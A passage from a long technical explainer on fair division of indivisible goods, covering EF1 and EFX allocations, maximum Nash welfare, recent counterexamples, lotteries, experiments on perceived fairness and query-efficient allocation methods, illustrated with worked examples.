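The algorithm starts by giving each item to whoever values it most, at a price equal to that value. For Ana and Ben the prices are 60 for the laptop, 25 for the bicycle, 15 for the lamp and 5 for the chair. Suppose the ties go to Ana. Her bundle then costs 90 and Ben's costs 15. Without the laptop hers costs 30, which is still more than Ben's. The laptop offers Ben as much value per unit of price as the lamp does, so the algorithm can move it to him. His bundle now costs 75, but without the laptop it costs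 15, which is less than the 30 for Ana's bicycle and chair, so the algorithm stops. If no such move had been possible, it would have raised some prices until one was.

The resulting allocation has a product of 2,250, a little below the maximum, but it is efficient in a stronger sense, called fractional Pareto efficiency, which means that even sharing items or drawing lots couldn't make someone better off without hurting anyone. Neither of the two allocations with a product of 2,400 has this property. If Ben has the laptop and Ana has the rest, she could give him the lamp in return for a one-fifth share in the laptop. She would lose 10 and gain 12, and he would lose 12 and gain 15.

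The algorithm of Barman and colleagues runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows with the size of the values and not just with the number of digits it takes to write them. This is no obstacle if people divide 1,000 points. Polynomial-time methods, which are fast even for values with many digits, exist for several special cases:

- For two agents, Aziz and colleagues found a method that takes of the order of $m^2$ steps and works for goods and chores alike. When all the items are goods, one agent starts with everything and gives items away, beginning with those that benefit the other agent most relative to what they cost, until the other agent's envy passes the EF1 test. If Ana starts with everything, she gives Ben the lamp and then the chair (which ties with the laptop), and the procedure stops there.
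- For any fixed number of agents, Mahara (2024), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Fair and Efficient Allocation*, gives a method that adds the agents one at a time and restores both properties at each step.
- If each agent uses only a few different values, Garg and Murhekar (2024), in *Computing Pareto-Optimal and Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, obtain EF1 and fractional efficiency in polynomial time. Maximizing the product remains NP-hard in such cases, even with three different values per agent.

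In 2024 Mahara called it an important open problem whether a polynomial-time method exists for any number of agents, and papers from July 2026 that review this work still mention none. Garg and Murhekar showed that the problem is in the class PLS, which means it can be solved by a series of small improvements, though the series may be extremely long.

Maximizing a product makes no sense for chores, because a larger product of burdens isn't better for anyone. For years, no one knew whether chores can always be divided in a way that is both EF1 and efficient. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar, 2026) reports that Mahara recently proved they can, for any number of agents with additive values.

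### Where EF1 and efficiency part

The results for goods in the last two subsections assume additive values. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that an allocation that is both EF1 and efficient may not exist when valuations are only subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. They could not settle the case of submodular valuations, a narrower class in which an item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. This class is natural, since a third umbrella adds less value than the first for most people. The question stayed open for about ten years.

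In July 2026 two teams independently found counterexamples. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar's has two agents and six goods. Each good covers some of seven features, and a bundle is worth the number of different features it covers:

| Good | Features covered for agent 1 | Features covered for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| $p_3$ | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| q | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
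| r | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| r′ | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Suppose agent 1 gets $p_1$, $p_3$ and r, which cover six features, and agent 2 gets $p_2$, q and r′, which cover five. Each agent values both bundles equally, so neither envies the other. But if agent 1 got $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and r′ instead, and agent 2 got q and r, agent 1 would have all seven features and agent 2 would still have five, so the envy-free allocation is inefficient.

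In the improved allocation, agent 2 also values agent 1's bundle at 7. Each good in that bundle covers just one feature that the others don't cover, so removing any one of them leaves 6, which is more than agent 2's 5, and the allocation isn't EF1. The only other efficient allocation is the mirror image, with agent 1 at 5 and agent 2 at 7. An agent needs both $p_1$ and $p_2$ to reach 7, because nothing else covers features 1 and 2, and that leaves the other agent with at most 5. The agents also can't both reach 6. Every other allocation is therefore worse than one of these two for at least one agent and better for neither.

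Maximum Nash welfare selects one of the two efficient allocations here, since 7 × 5 = 35 is the largest possible product of values. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, for submodular values, it guarantees a condition weaker than EF1: agent i must value her own bundle at least as much as she would gain by adding j's bundle, minus one item, to it. In the example, agent 2's bundle is worth 5 to her, and adding agent 1's whole bundle would gain her only 2, so the condition holds.

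Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar also proved that six goods is the minimum for a counterexample with two submodular agents. In their example some goods add nothing to some bundles, and they asked whether the conflict disappears if every additional good adds some value. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) showed that it doesn't, but that the smallest counterexample for two agents then has eight goods. With seven or fewer goods, two such agents always have an allocation that is both EF1 and efficient, even if their valuations aren't submodular.

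Teh's proof for seven or fewer goods starts with the bundles that would leave an agent failing the EF1 test if the other agent got the rest. For each agent, call the most valuable of these bundles S, and the rest of the goods T. The agent passes the test with any bundle they value more than S. This includes S plus any one good, because an extra good always adds value. It also includes T minus any one good, because failing the test with S means the agent prefers T to S even after T loses any one good.

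If the two agents have safe bundles that don't overlap, each can have one, and any leftover goods can go to either agent. The resulting allocation is EF1, and it stays EF1 if we make Pareto improvements until none remain, because these never lower either agent's value. This fails only if every safe bundle of this kind for one agent overlaps every such bundle for the other. The two agents' divisions into S and T together split the goods into four groups, and Teh showed that for all the bundles to overlap, the groups must contain at least 1, 2, 2 and 3 goods, for a total of at least eight.

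The eight-good counterexample adapts one from Mackenzie and Suzuki's *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026). There are three goods of type A and five of type B, and an agent's value depends only on how many of each type they have. In Teh's version, only allocations that give each agent four goods are EF1, and both agents would prefer some division into three and five to any of these. For example, if agent 1 has one A and three Bs, and agent 2 has the rest, their values are 50 and 46. Giving agent 1 all five Bs and agent 2 all three As would raise these values to 53 and 47, but the allocation would not be EF1, because agent 2 would prefer agent 1's bundle even with one good removed.

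The losses in these examples are small. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's original example, both agents could gain about 4% over any EF1 allocation. For two agents with subadditive valuations, there is always an EF1 allocation that can't be improved by more than about 41% for both at once, and they proved that this bound is tight. One can instead require efficiency and relax EF1. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar showed that two submodular agents always have an efficient allocation in which each values their own bundle at least two-thirds as much as the other's bundle with one item removed. The best fraction that can be guaranteed lies between two-thirds and three-quarters.

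For some non-additive valuations, an allocation that is both EF1 and efficient always exists. This is true if all the agents have the same submodular valuation, or if one agent's valuation is submodular and the others share an additive one. Mackenzie and Suzuki proved the same for a class of valuations in which everyone agrees on the value of each item but disagrees about which items are useful together. In general, though, deciding whether such an allocation exists is NP-hard, even for three agents with submodular valuations.

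### Choosing a procedure

| | Round robin | Envy-cycle elimination | Maximum Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | Favourite among the remaining items | Which of two bundles they prefer | A number for every item |
| Valuations for which it is EF1 | Additive | Any monotone | Additive |
| Pareto efficient | Not always | Not always | Always, if additive |
| Computation | One pick per item | Of the order of $mn^3$ steps | NP-hard, but often seconds in practice |
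| Ana's and Ben's values | 70 and 25 if Ana goes first | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40, or 40 and 60 |

Round robin is the natural choice for a family, since it needs no computer and anyone can see why it is fair. Reversing the order in every other round is better, because otherwise the same person always goes first. When people are willing to put numbers on items, and an item's value to someone depends little on what else they get, maximum Nash welfare is worth the extra effort because it wastes nothing. If there are too many people or items to compute it, the price method also gives an EF1 allocation that wastes nothing.

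Envy-cycle elimination is for items that interact, like left and right shoes or the players on a team. It requires people to compare bundles, which takes more thought than comparing items. The resulting allocation may also leave room for a trade that everyone likes. Before agreeing to a trade, people can check whether the new allocation would still be EF1.

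## Deciding whether EF1 is fair enough

When Ana has the laptop and the bicycle, Ben values his lamp and chair at 20 and her bundle at 80, yet the allocation passes EF1. No EF1 allocation could treat him worse. Let V be an agent's total value for all the items and x their value for the best one. With two agents and additive values, EF1 means that the other bundle is worth at most x more than the agent's own. The two bundles add up to V, so the agent's own bundle is worth at least

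$$\frac{V - x}{2}.$$

For Ben this is (100 − 60)/2 = 20. If no item were worth more than 2 to him, he would be sure of at least 49. EF1 is therefore demanding when there are many items of similar value and lax when one item is worth far more than the rest.

Some of this comes from the items, not the standard. Suppose ten siblings all value a house at 60% of an estate, and the rest of the estate consists of small items. EF1 lets the sibling with the house take a tenth of the small items too, which leaves the other nine with 4% each. Even if that sibling got only the house, the others would have just 4.4% each. Ben's share could improve much more, because giving him the bicycle would double his value to 40.

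EF1 also considers each pair of agents separately, so an allocation can pass even though it is bad for everyone. Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Division through Information Withholding*, give this example:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | Good 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

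Suppose agent 1 gets goods 1 and 2, agent 2 gets goods 3 and 4, and agent 3 gets goods 5 and 6. Everyone values their own pair at 2 and each of the other pairs at 5, with one good worth 4 and the other worth 1. Removing the good worth 4 leaves 1, so the allocation is EF1. But each of the six cases of envy requires removing a different good, so between them they require removing every good. If each agent instead had the two goods they value at 4, everyone would have 8 and nobody would envy anyone.

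### Envy-freeness up to any item

EFX closes the gap that Ben falls into. It uses the same inequality as EF1, but the inequality has to hold for every item in the envied bundle, including the least valuable one:

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \quad \text{for every } g \in A_j.$$

(Some versions exempt items that agent i values at zero.) Under EFX, whoever gets the laptop can have nothing else, because removing any extra item would still leave a bundle worth at least 60, while the other person's is worth at most 40. This rules out the allocation that leaves Ben with the lamp and the chair. Only two of the nine EF1 allocations are EFX, and in both, one person has 60 and the other has 40. In Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026), Ioannis Caragiannis, who helped introduce EFX in 2016, calls EFX the available property "closest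 to fairness".

A version of "I cut, you choose" due to Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden always gives two agents with monotone valuations an EFX allocation. Ana splits the items into two bundles. As long as she would still prefer the better bundle even without some item in it, she moves the item whose removal lowers that bundle's value least to the other bundle. Ben then picks the bundle he prefers, so he has no envy. Whichever bundle Ana is left with, she would not prefer Ben's after any one item was removed from it. If she starts with the laptop and bicycle in one bundle and the lamp and chair in the other, she moves the bicycle, because the laptop alone is worth 60 to her and the other bundle only 15. She then stops, because removing the laptop would leave its bundle empty.

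Three agents are much harder to handle than two, because a transfer that satisfies one pair can upset the third agent. In 2020, Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg and Kurt Mehlhorn proved that three agents with additive valuations always have an EFX allocation. Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026) relaxed the conditions further in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation*. One agent can now have any monotone valuation, provided that the other two meet a condition. For any two ways of splitting the same set of goods in two, it must never happen that one of them prefers both parts of the first split to both parts of the second, while the other prefers both parts of the second to both parts of the first. Two agents with additive valuations always meet this condition, because the parts of each split add up to the same total.

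### Three agents and eight goods

The condition cannot simply be dropped. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, constructed a case with three agents and eight goods in which no allocation is EFX. The goods are two each of types A, B and C, plus single goods x and y. Agent a values a bundle by the best combination in it:

| Best combination in the bundle | Value to agent a |
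|---|---|
| B, C and x | 7 |
| A and y | 6 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and x | 4 |
| y with B or C | 3 |
| A with B or C | 2 |
| Anything else | 1 |

For agent b, swap the letters A and B in the table, and for agent c, swap A and C.

With the top row left out for now, Akrami and colleagues show that every agent needs at least two goods, and that the agent who gets y must have exactly y and one good of their own type. If this is agent a, then b and c divide one A, two Bs, two Cs and x. To pass the test, b needs either B and x or A and C, and c needs either C and x or A and B. Only one x and one A are left, so one of them must take x and the other must take A. If b takes x, then b has B and x, and c has A and B. If c also got a C, removing the B would leave A and C, which b values at 5, more than the 4 that b has, so both Cs must go to b. Apart from relabelling, the only EFX allocation gives A and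 y to a, B, C, C and x to b, and A and B to c.

With the top row restored, removing one C from b's bundle leaves B, C and x. These are worth 7 to a, whose own bundle is worth 6, so this allocation fails too.

We also need to check that the top row doesn't make some other allocation acceptable. If nobody holds their own seven-point combination, the row only makes other people's bundles more attractive, so it can't help. All three combinations contain x, so at most one agent can hold theirs. Suppose a holds B, C and x. After C is removed from that bundle, the remaining B and x are worth 4 to b, who can match this without x only by having B and y, or A and C. Similarly, c needs C and y, or A and B. If b took B and y, there would be no y or B left for c, and if c took C and y, there would be no y or C left for b. So b must have A and C, and c must have A and B. Only y is left, and whoever gets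 it will have a bundle containing B and y, or C and y, along with at least one other good. The pair is worth 6 to b if it is B and y, or to c if it is C and y, and that agent's own bundle is worth only 5.

Akrami and colleagues came to this tidy example later, after a computer search. A computer can quickly test any one set of preferences over eight goods, because there are only 3⁸ = 6,561 allocations. But each agent can rank the 256 possible bundles in an enormous number of ways. The team therefore wrote a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some set of preferences allows no EFX allocation, and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a solution or proves that none exists. For seven goods the solver proved that there was no counterexample, and the structure of that proof led the team to one with eight.

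The first counterexample consisted of three rankings of all 256 bundles. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*, objected that it was hard to check by hand or to see why it worked, and they built a symmetric one in which the agents differ only in how they label the goods. The two teams then worked together on the version above. Their paper also contains a pen-and-paper proof that three agents with seven or fewer goods always have an EFX allocation, so a counterexample with three agents needs at least eight goods.

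Assuming diminishing returns doesn't help either. EFX depends only on which of two bundles an agent prefers, and Akrami and colleagues show how to replace the numbers in the table with submodular ones that preserve every strict preference. They also extend the example to any larger number of agents, provided there are at least five more goods than agents.

One response is to require only a fraction α of EFX, so that each agent values their own bundle at least α times as much as another agent's bundle with any one item removed. Ben values his own bundle at 20 and the laptop at 60, so α = 1/3 here.

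| Valuations | Fraction that is always possible | Fraction that is sometimes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Any monotone | None | Any above 0 |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | Any above 0.891 |
| Submodular | 1/2 | Any above 0.958 |
| Additive | 0.618 | None known |

Even the weakest positive guarantee in the table would rule out Ben's bundle. Another response is to leave something out. With three agents, setting aside at most one good always allows an EFX division of the rest, which may be acceptable if that good is a lamp.

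For goods with additive valuations and four or more agents, nobody knows whether an EFX allocation always exists. One always exists for four agents with up to nine goods, and for any number of agents with at most three different valuations among them. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* challenges AI models to find a table of whole-number values with no EFX allocation, and notes that there may be no such table.

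### Additive chores

The corresponding question for chores now has an answer. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, proved that for any number of agents from four upwards, there are additive chores with no EFX allocation. Their example for four agents has 13 chores, with these costs:

| | 3 large chores | 5 chores of type B | 5 chores of type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 each | 1 each | 7 each |
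| Agents 3 and 4 | 20 each | 7 each | 1 each |

For chores, EFX requires that removing any one chore from an envious agent's bundle eliminates the envy. So each agent's bundle, without its lowest-cost chore, must cost them no more than anyone else's bundle. All the chores together cost each agent 100, so some bundle costs them 25 or less, and their own bundle without that chore can cost them at most 25.

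An agent with all three large chores would have a remainder of at least 40. An agent with two would have a remainder of at least 20, and the other three bundles would cost at most 60 in total, so each would have to cost exactly 20. One of these bundles would be the third large chore alone, and the other two would share the five type C chores, which cost 7 each. One of those two would then have at least three type C chores, which cost 21, so this is impossible. So three agents have one large chore each, and the fourth has none. The costs are symmetric, so we can assume the fourth is agent 1.

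If another agent thinks agent 1's bundle costs less than 20, that agent must hold only a large chore, and the remaining two agents can each have at most one small chore besides their large one. Agent 1 then has at least eight of the ten small chores and a remainder of at least 23, more than the 20 for the lone large chore. So agent 1's bundle must cost every other agent at least 20. It must contain at least three type B chores, because with only two it would cost agents 3 and 4 at most 19, and by the same argument it contains at least three of type C. Agent 1's remainder is then at least 23. Each of the other bundles must also cost agent 1 at least 23, which requires a type C chore, because a large chore and the two remaining type B chores cost only 22. But there are three other bundles and at most two type C chores left.

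### Lotteries over EF1 allocations

Ben may mind his 40 less if he had an equal chance of getting the laptop. A lottery is fair ex ante if the expected bundles before the draw are fair, and fair ex post if every allocation it can produce is fair. Tossing a coin for the whole collection is envy-free ex ante, but ex post one person has everything.

Ana and Ben can do better by tossing a coin for the laptop and giving the loser the other three items. Each then expects (60 + 40)/2 = 50 and values the other's prospects at 50 too. Whoever wins, the allocation is EF1, and in this case even EFX.

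Tossing a coin to decide who picks first in round robin also works for any two agents with additive values. In general, the agent who picks kth among n gets items worth at least as much to them as their kth favourite, their (k + n)th favourite, and so on. If the order is random, each agent's expected value is at least 1/n of their value for all the items, so the lottery is proportional ex ante. For two agents, this is the same as being envy-free ex ante.

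Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, showed that this breaks down with three agents. Setting the parameter in their example to 0.1 and multiplying by 10 gives these values:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 11 | 6 | 10 |

Over the six possible picking orders, agent 1 gets good 1 three times, good 2 once and good 3 twice, for an average value of 55/6, or about 9.17. Agent 2 gets good 2 five times and good 3 once. Agent 1 values agent 2's goods at 56/6 on average, or about 9.33, so agent 1 envies agent 2 ex ante.

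Their solution, whose journal version is by Aziz, Freeman and colleagues (2024), builds on an older procedure in which all agents "eat" their favourite remaining good at the same speed until each has eaten the equivalent of one whole good. Nobody envies anyone else's portions, because each agent was always eating what they liked best among the goods that were left. Each portion then becomes the agent's probability of receiving that good. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann, there is always a lottery that gives each agent one whole good with exactly these probabilities. After the draw, the next round starts with the goods that remain.

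In the example, agent 1 eats half of good 1 and a quarter of each of the others, worth 9.5. Agent 2 eats three quarters of good 2 and a quarter of good 3, which agent 1 values at 9. The lottery that matches these portions has three outcomes:

| Goods for agents 1, 2 and 3 | Probability with eating | Probability with random picking order |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
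| 3, 2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The possible allocations are the same, and slightly changing their probabilities is enough to remove the envy. When there are more goods than agents, the result is also EF1 ex post. Each agent values the good they receive in one round at least as much as any good left for later rounds, so the proof for round robin applies.

Doing this can mean giving up efficiency. Suppose agent 1 values two goods at 1 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 3. EF1 requires giving each agent one good. If agent 1 gets the second good, splitting it would be more efficient. Agent 1 could take the first good and half of the second, still worth 2, and agent 2's value would rise from 1 to 1.5. Combining EF1 with fractional Pareto efficiency therefore means always giving the second good to agent 2, which leaves agent 1 with 1 out of 3 every time. Maximum Nash welfare also gives the second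 good to agent 2, since 1 × 3 is larger than 2 × 1. If the same people divide similar things every year, the same person loses every year. The 2020 paper left open whether a lottery can be envy-free ex ante while every outcome is EF1 and Pareto efficient in the ordinary sense.

Combining lotteries with EFX is harder. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that a lottery can be half envy-free ex ante while every outcome is EF1 and half EFX. If each item takes one of only two values, a lottery can be fully envy-free ex ante while every outcome is fully EFX.

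### What people accept

None of this shows whether people find EF1 allocations fair. Hosseini and colleagues approached the question by counting how many goods their owners would have to hide to eliminate all envy. In the example with three agents and six goods, all six must be hidden. With the four procedures they tested (round robin, envy-cycle elimination, maximum Nash welfare and the price method), n agents never have to hide more than n − 1 goods in total, because hiding one good per bundle is enough and at least one agent is not envied.

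On 2,212 real cases from Spliddit, three of the four procedures almost never had to hide more than three goods, while the fourth, envy-cycle elimination, did noticeably worse. This is limited evidence, because 1,821 of the cases had three people, for whom hiding two goods is always enough. In more informative simulations with five to ten agents, round robin and the price method usually hid three goods or fewer, although the guarantee allows up to nine.

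Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022), in *Hide, Not Seek*, then tested the idea on 360 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant played a pirate whose captain had divided nine or ten goods among three or five crew members. In each of twelve questions, they saw what every good was worth to them and could either keep their bundle or swap it for another pirate's. The researchers treated a swap as a sign of envy. They assigned 120 people to each of three conditions:

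- EF1 allocations in which different people's envy depended on removing different goods
- "strong" EF1 allocations, in which removing one good per bundle ended everybody's envy
- allocations that were envy-free once up to two goods were hidden, with those goods out of sight

People in the strong EF1 group swapped 61% as often as those in the ordinary EF1 group, and people in the hidden-goods group swapped 17% as often. The hidden-goods rate is low partly because some of that group's questions used allocations that were already envy-free, so no goods were hidden. But even when one or two goods were hidden, people swapped only 30% to 37% as often as in the strong EF1 group.

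People in the hidden-goods group were worse than those in the strong EF1 group at telling which bundle was better, and they took longer to decide. They swapped about a third as often when another pirate's bundle was worth more, and 4.5 times as often when their own was the best. Participants also earned a bonus for collecting valuable goods, so the swaps measured whether they could see a better bundle, not whether they felt wronged. One participant said that in real life they would not swap, because it would be unfair to the other person. The experiment therefore does not show that hiding goods makes a division fairer. Its clearest lesson for EF1 is that people who can see all the bundles notice the envy it leaves.

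Other experiments suggest that people also care about whether everyone gets equal value. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) describes one in which people discussed how to divide goods under a time limit and chose equal-value divisions far more often than envy-free ones. By that standard, Ben's bundle is unfair because it is worth 20 to him while Ana's is worth 85 to her, a comparison that EF1 and EFX don't make. Having a say in the division seems to matter as well. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which, about a third of the time, participants judged Spliddit's divisions less fair than those from a group discussion, and a 2019 study in which people rated Spliddit's results as fairer after they had a chance to change them.

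### Guarantees in practice

Spliddit divides goods by maximizing Nash welfare, so its divisions are EF1 and Pareto efficient, but they aren't guaranteed to be EFX or to treat people equally over repeated divisions.

Course allocation at Wharton builds on Eric Budish's proposal, which gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for course prices at which everyone can have their favourite affordable schedule. EF1 follows from the nearly equal budgets. Suppose that every budget is at least 100 and less than 125 tokens, and that nobody takes more than five courses. If Ana envies Ben's schedule, it must cost more than her budget, or she would have chosen it. But Ben paid less than 125, and his most expensive course accounts for at least a fifth of what he paid, so his other courses cost less than 100 together. Ana could have afforded those but chose her own schedule, so removing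 that one course ends her envy. The argument doesn't need additive values, so it still holds when courses overlap or build on each other. Prices that fill every course exactly may not exist, so the proposal compromises by allowing a small mismatch between seats demanded and seats available.

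## Asking for values with few questions

The procedures described so far need a lot of information. *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (Oh, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2018) reports that ten siblings who divided 1,400 items on Spliddit prepared a spreadsheet with a value for every item. An allocator who can choose what to ask may need far fewer values, because finding an EF1 allocation does not require knowing what each item is worth.

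### Two kinds of question

An agent answers a value query by giving a number for what a bundle is worth to them, and a comparison query by saying which of two bundles they prefer. Bundles in either kind of query can be any size, so one answer can cover half the items in an estate.

Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced comparison queries to this field in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries*. They argue that people find comparisons easier to answer than requests for numbers, and that comparisons protect privacy because each answer reveals very little. Two value queries can always replace one comparison, since the allocator can ask for each bundle's value and see which is larger. Comparisons can't always replace value queries, because the allocator can know that Ana prefers the piano to the car without knowing by how much.

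Researchers usually count the questions an allocator needs in the worst case. Choosing between a lamp and a chair counts the same as choosing between two piles of 700 items, so this measure understates the effort required by methods that ask about large bundles.

### Cutting a line of items

For two agents, Oh and colleagues adapt "I cut, you choose":

1. Lay the items out in a line, in any order.
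2. Find an item g at which Ana's preference switches. She likes the items to the left of g no more than the rest of the line, but once g joins the left side, she likes that side at least as much as what remains on the right.
3. Set g aside and ask Ana which side she prefers without it. Add g to the other side.
4. Ben takes the bundle he prefers, and Ana gets the remaining one.

Ben doesn't envy Ana because he chose his bundle. If Ana gets the bundle with g, step 2 ensures that she likes it at least as much as Ben's. If she gets the other bundle, removing g from Ben's leaves the side she liked less in step 3. The allocation is therefore EF1.

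Suppose the line consists of eight items, which Ana values as follows:

| | Lamp | Mirror | Desk | Radio | Piano | Rug | Clock | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | 5 | 8 | 20 | 3 | 30 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| Running total | 5 | 13 | 33 | 36 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 100 |

The allocator doesn't know these numbers, so it starts by asking Ana to compare the first four items with the last four. She prefers the last four (64 against 36), so g must be the piano or something to its right. The allocator then asks her to compare the first six with the last two. She prefers the first six (78 against 22), so g is the piano or the rug. When asked a third time, she also prefers the first five to the last three (66 against 34), so g is the piano.

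For the fourth question, Ana compares the bundles without the piano. She prefers the lamp, mirror, desk and radio (36) to the rug, clock and vase (34), so the piano is added to the second bundle. For the fifth question, Ben chooses a bundle. If he takes the one with the piano, Ana has 36 and values his bundle at 64, or 34 without the piano.

With value queries and additive valuations, the allocator needs six numbers. Ana gives her total and her values for the first four, the first five and the first six items, and Ben gives his total and his value for one of the bundles. A full table of both people's values would take 16.

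Each question in step 2 halves the number of places where g can be, so doubling the number of items adds only one question. Two people can therefore divide 1,400 items with 13 comparisons, whereas checking whether a given division of those items is EF1 can take at least 1,398. The search works for any monotone valuations, and Ana can break ties however she likes. But it does not find an efficient allocation, because the allocator never learns which individual items each person especially wants.

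No method can do much better than this. Suppose Ana and Ben value the same two items at 1 each and everything else at 0. An EF1 allocation must give each of them one of these two items. The allocator asks what bundles are worth, and in the worst case the answer is 2 if the bundle contains at least half of the items that could still be valuable, and 0 otherwise. Each answer rules out at most half of these candidates. As long as more than two candidates remain, any division gives two of them to the same person, and those might be the valuable pair. With 1,400 items, the allocator therefore needs at least ten value queries.

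Finding an EFX allocation can take far more queries than finding an EF1 allocation. Oh and colleagues proved that for two agents with identical additive valuations and an odd number m of items, EFX takes at least (m − 1)/2 value queries in the worst case. Suppose there are 1,401 items, and every answer equals the number of items in the bundle, as if each were worth 1. The allocator has to split the items into 700 and 701. If one of the 701 were worth slightly less than 1 and another slightly more, removing the less valuable one would leave a bundle worth more than 700, and the allocation would not be EFX. With fewer than 700 answers, the allocator can't rule out every such shift in the values. EF1 only requires that one of the 701 items be worth at least 1, which is certain if they are worth 701 together. Fourteen value queries are enough to find an EF1 allocation of the same items. Without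 additivity, the number of queries needed for EFX can grow exponentially with the number of items.

### Three or more agents

Oh and colleagues also found a method for three agents with additive valuations that needs on the order of log m value queries, and Bu and colleagues later did the same with comparisons. The 2018 method adapts a procedure for cutting cakes. One agent divides the items into three bundles and would accept any of them under EF1. If the other two have different favourites, each takes their favourite and the divider gets the third. If they have the same favourite, one of them removes items from it until it is no better than their second choice.

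A piece of cake can be trimmed to match the value of the second choice exactly, but the last item removed from a bundle may be worth so much that the trimmed bundle is worth far less than the second choice. The allocator therefore has to search the trimmings for up to three such valuable items and treat them separately.

For any fixed number of agents with identical valuations, the number of questions could scale with log m, but in August 2026 *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* still described the case of four agents with different tastes as open. Putting the items into groups and dividing the groups doesn't work. If 1,400 items are in groups of ten, an allocation that is EF1 for the groups only ensures that envy ends after ten items are removed.

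In November 2026, two teams solved the problem for any number of agents with additive valuations. Both ask about a few valuable items individually and divide the rest in bulk. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi (2026), in *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose a small "core" of items and ask every agent for the value of each one. To find a valuable item for some agent, the allocator asks about two halves of a pile, keeps the half worth more, and repeats this until one item is left.
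2. Divide the other items into n bundles that every agent considers equally valuable, pretending for now that some items can be split. There is always a way to do this that splits at most n(n − 1) items.
3. Take the split items out of the bundles and ask everyone what each of them is worth.
4. Starting from the n bundles, hand out the core and the split items one at a time by envy-cycle elimination.
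5. If somebody envies a bundle that received nothing in step 4, add the split item that this person values most to the core and return to step 2.

As always with envy-cycle elimination, any bundle that received an item in step 4 passes the EF1 test, so only an untouched bundle can fail it. After step 3, each untouched bundle is worth at most 1/n of the non-core items to any agent, so an agent who envies one must have very little. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi show that this can happen only if some split item is worth a lot to that agent compared with the core. Step 5 moves that item into the core. Every 2n items added on an agent's account at least double the core's value to that agent, not counting the core's n best items. This doubling can happen only about log m times, so the process ends.

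Step 2 needs few questions because the allocator asks about blocks of items. It starts with all the non-core items in a single block, which the n bundles share equally. It cuts the block in half, asks every agent about the halves, and then shifts shares between bundles, without changing any agent's value for any bundle, until at most n(n − 1) blocks are still split. It then halves those blocks and repeats the process until each split block is a single item. For four agents and 1,400 items, this takes at most 11 rounds of halving and 1,060 value queries, compared with 5,600 for the full table.

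The whole procedure may have to repeat this step many times, and it uses on the order of $n^5 (\log m)^2$ value queries in total. Lin and colleagues' method needs only comparisons, on the order of $n^8 \log m$ of them, and covers chores as well as goods. For any fixed number of agents, $\log m$ is the best possible dependence on the number of items. The method sets aside the items that matter most to someone, divides the rest into n − 1 bundles that are balanced for everybody, and gradually moves items from the ends of those bundles into an empty one. A theorem from topology guarantees a stopping point at which the agents can share out the n bundles fairly, and the allocator then puts back the items set aside. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi's method runs in polynomial time, but they estimate that a straightforward implementation of Lin and colleagues' method takes $m^{O(n)}$ steps.

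AI models contributed to both results. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi found their proofs with the help of ChatGPT Astra. Lin and colleagues worked with several OpenAI models, one of which proposed a search that needed on the order of $n^{23} \log m$ comparisons. The researchers couldn't understand it well enough to check it, and designed one themselves that needs fewer comparisons.

These bounds would not have helped the ten siblings. For ten agents and 1,400 items, one pass through step 2 could take 19,810 value queries, more than the 14,000 entries in their spreadsheet. Even for four agents, the worst-case bound in the proof is lower than the total number of values only when there are several hundred thousand items. Lin and colleagues count an item as small only if it is worth at most 1/16,384 of the remaining pool to each of four agents, which is impossible with fewer than 16,384 items. The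 number of questions need not grow in proportion to the number of items, but a family would still do better with round robin.

Both methods also depend on additivity. For other monotone valuations, envy-cycle elimination needs on the order of nm value queries, and nobody knows whether the number of queries can grow only as log m for every fixed number of agents.

### Wrong answers

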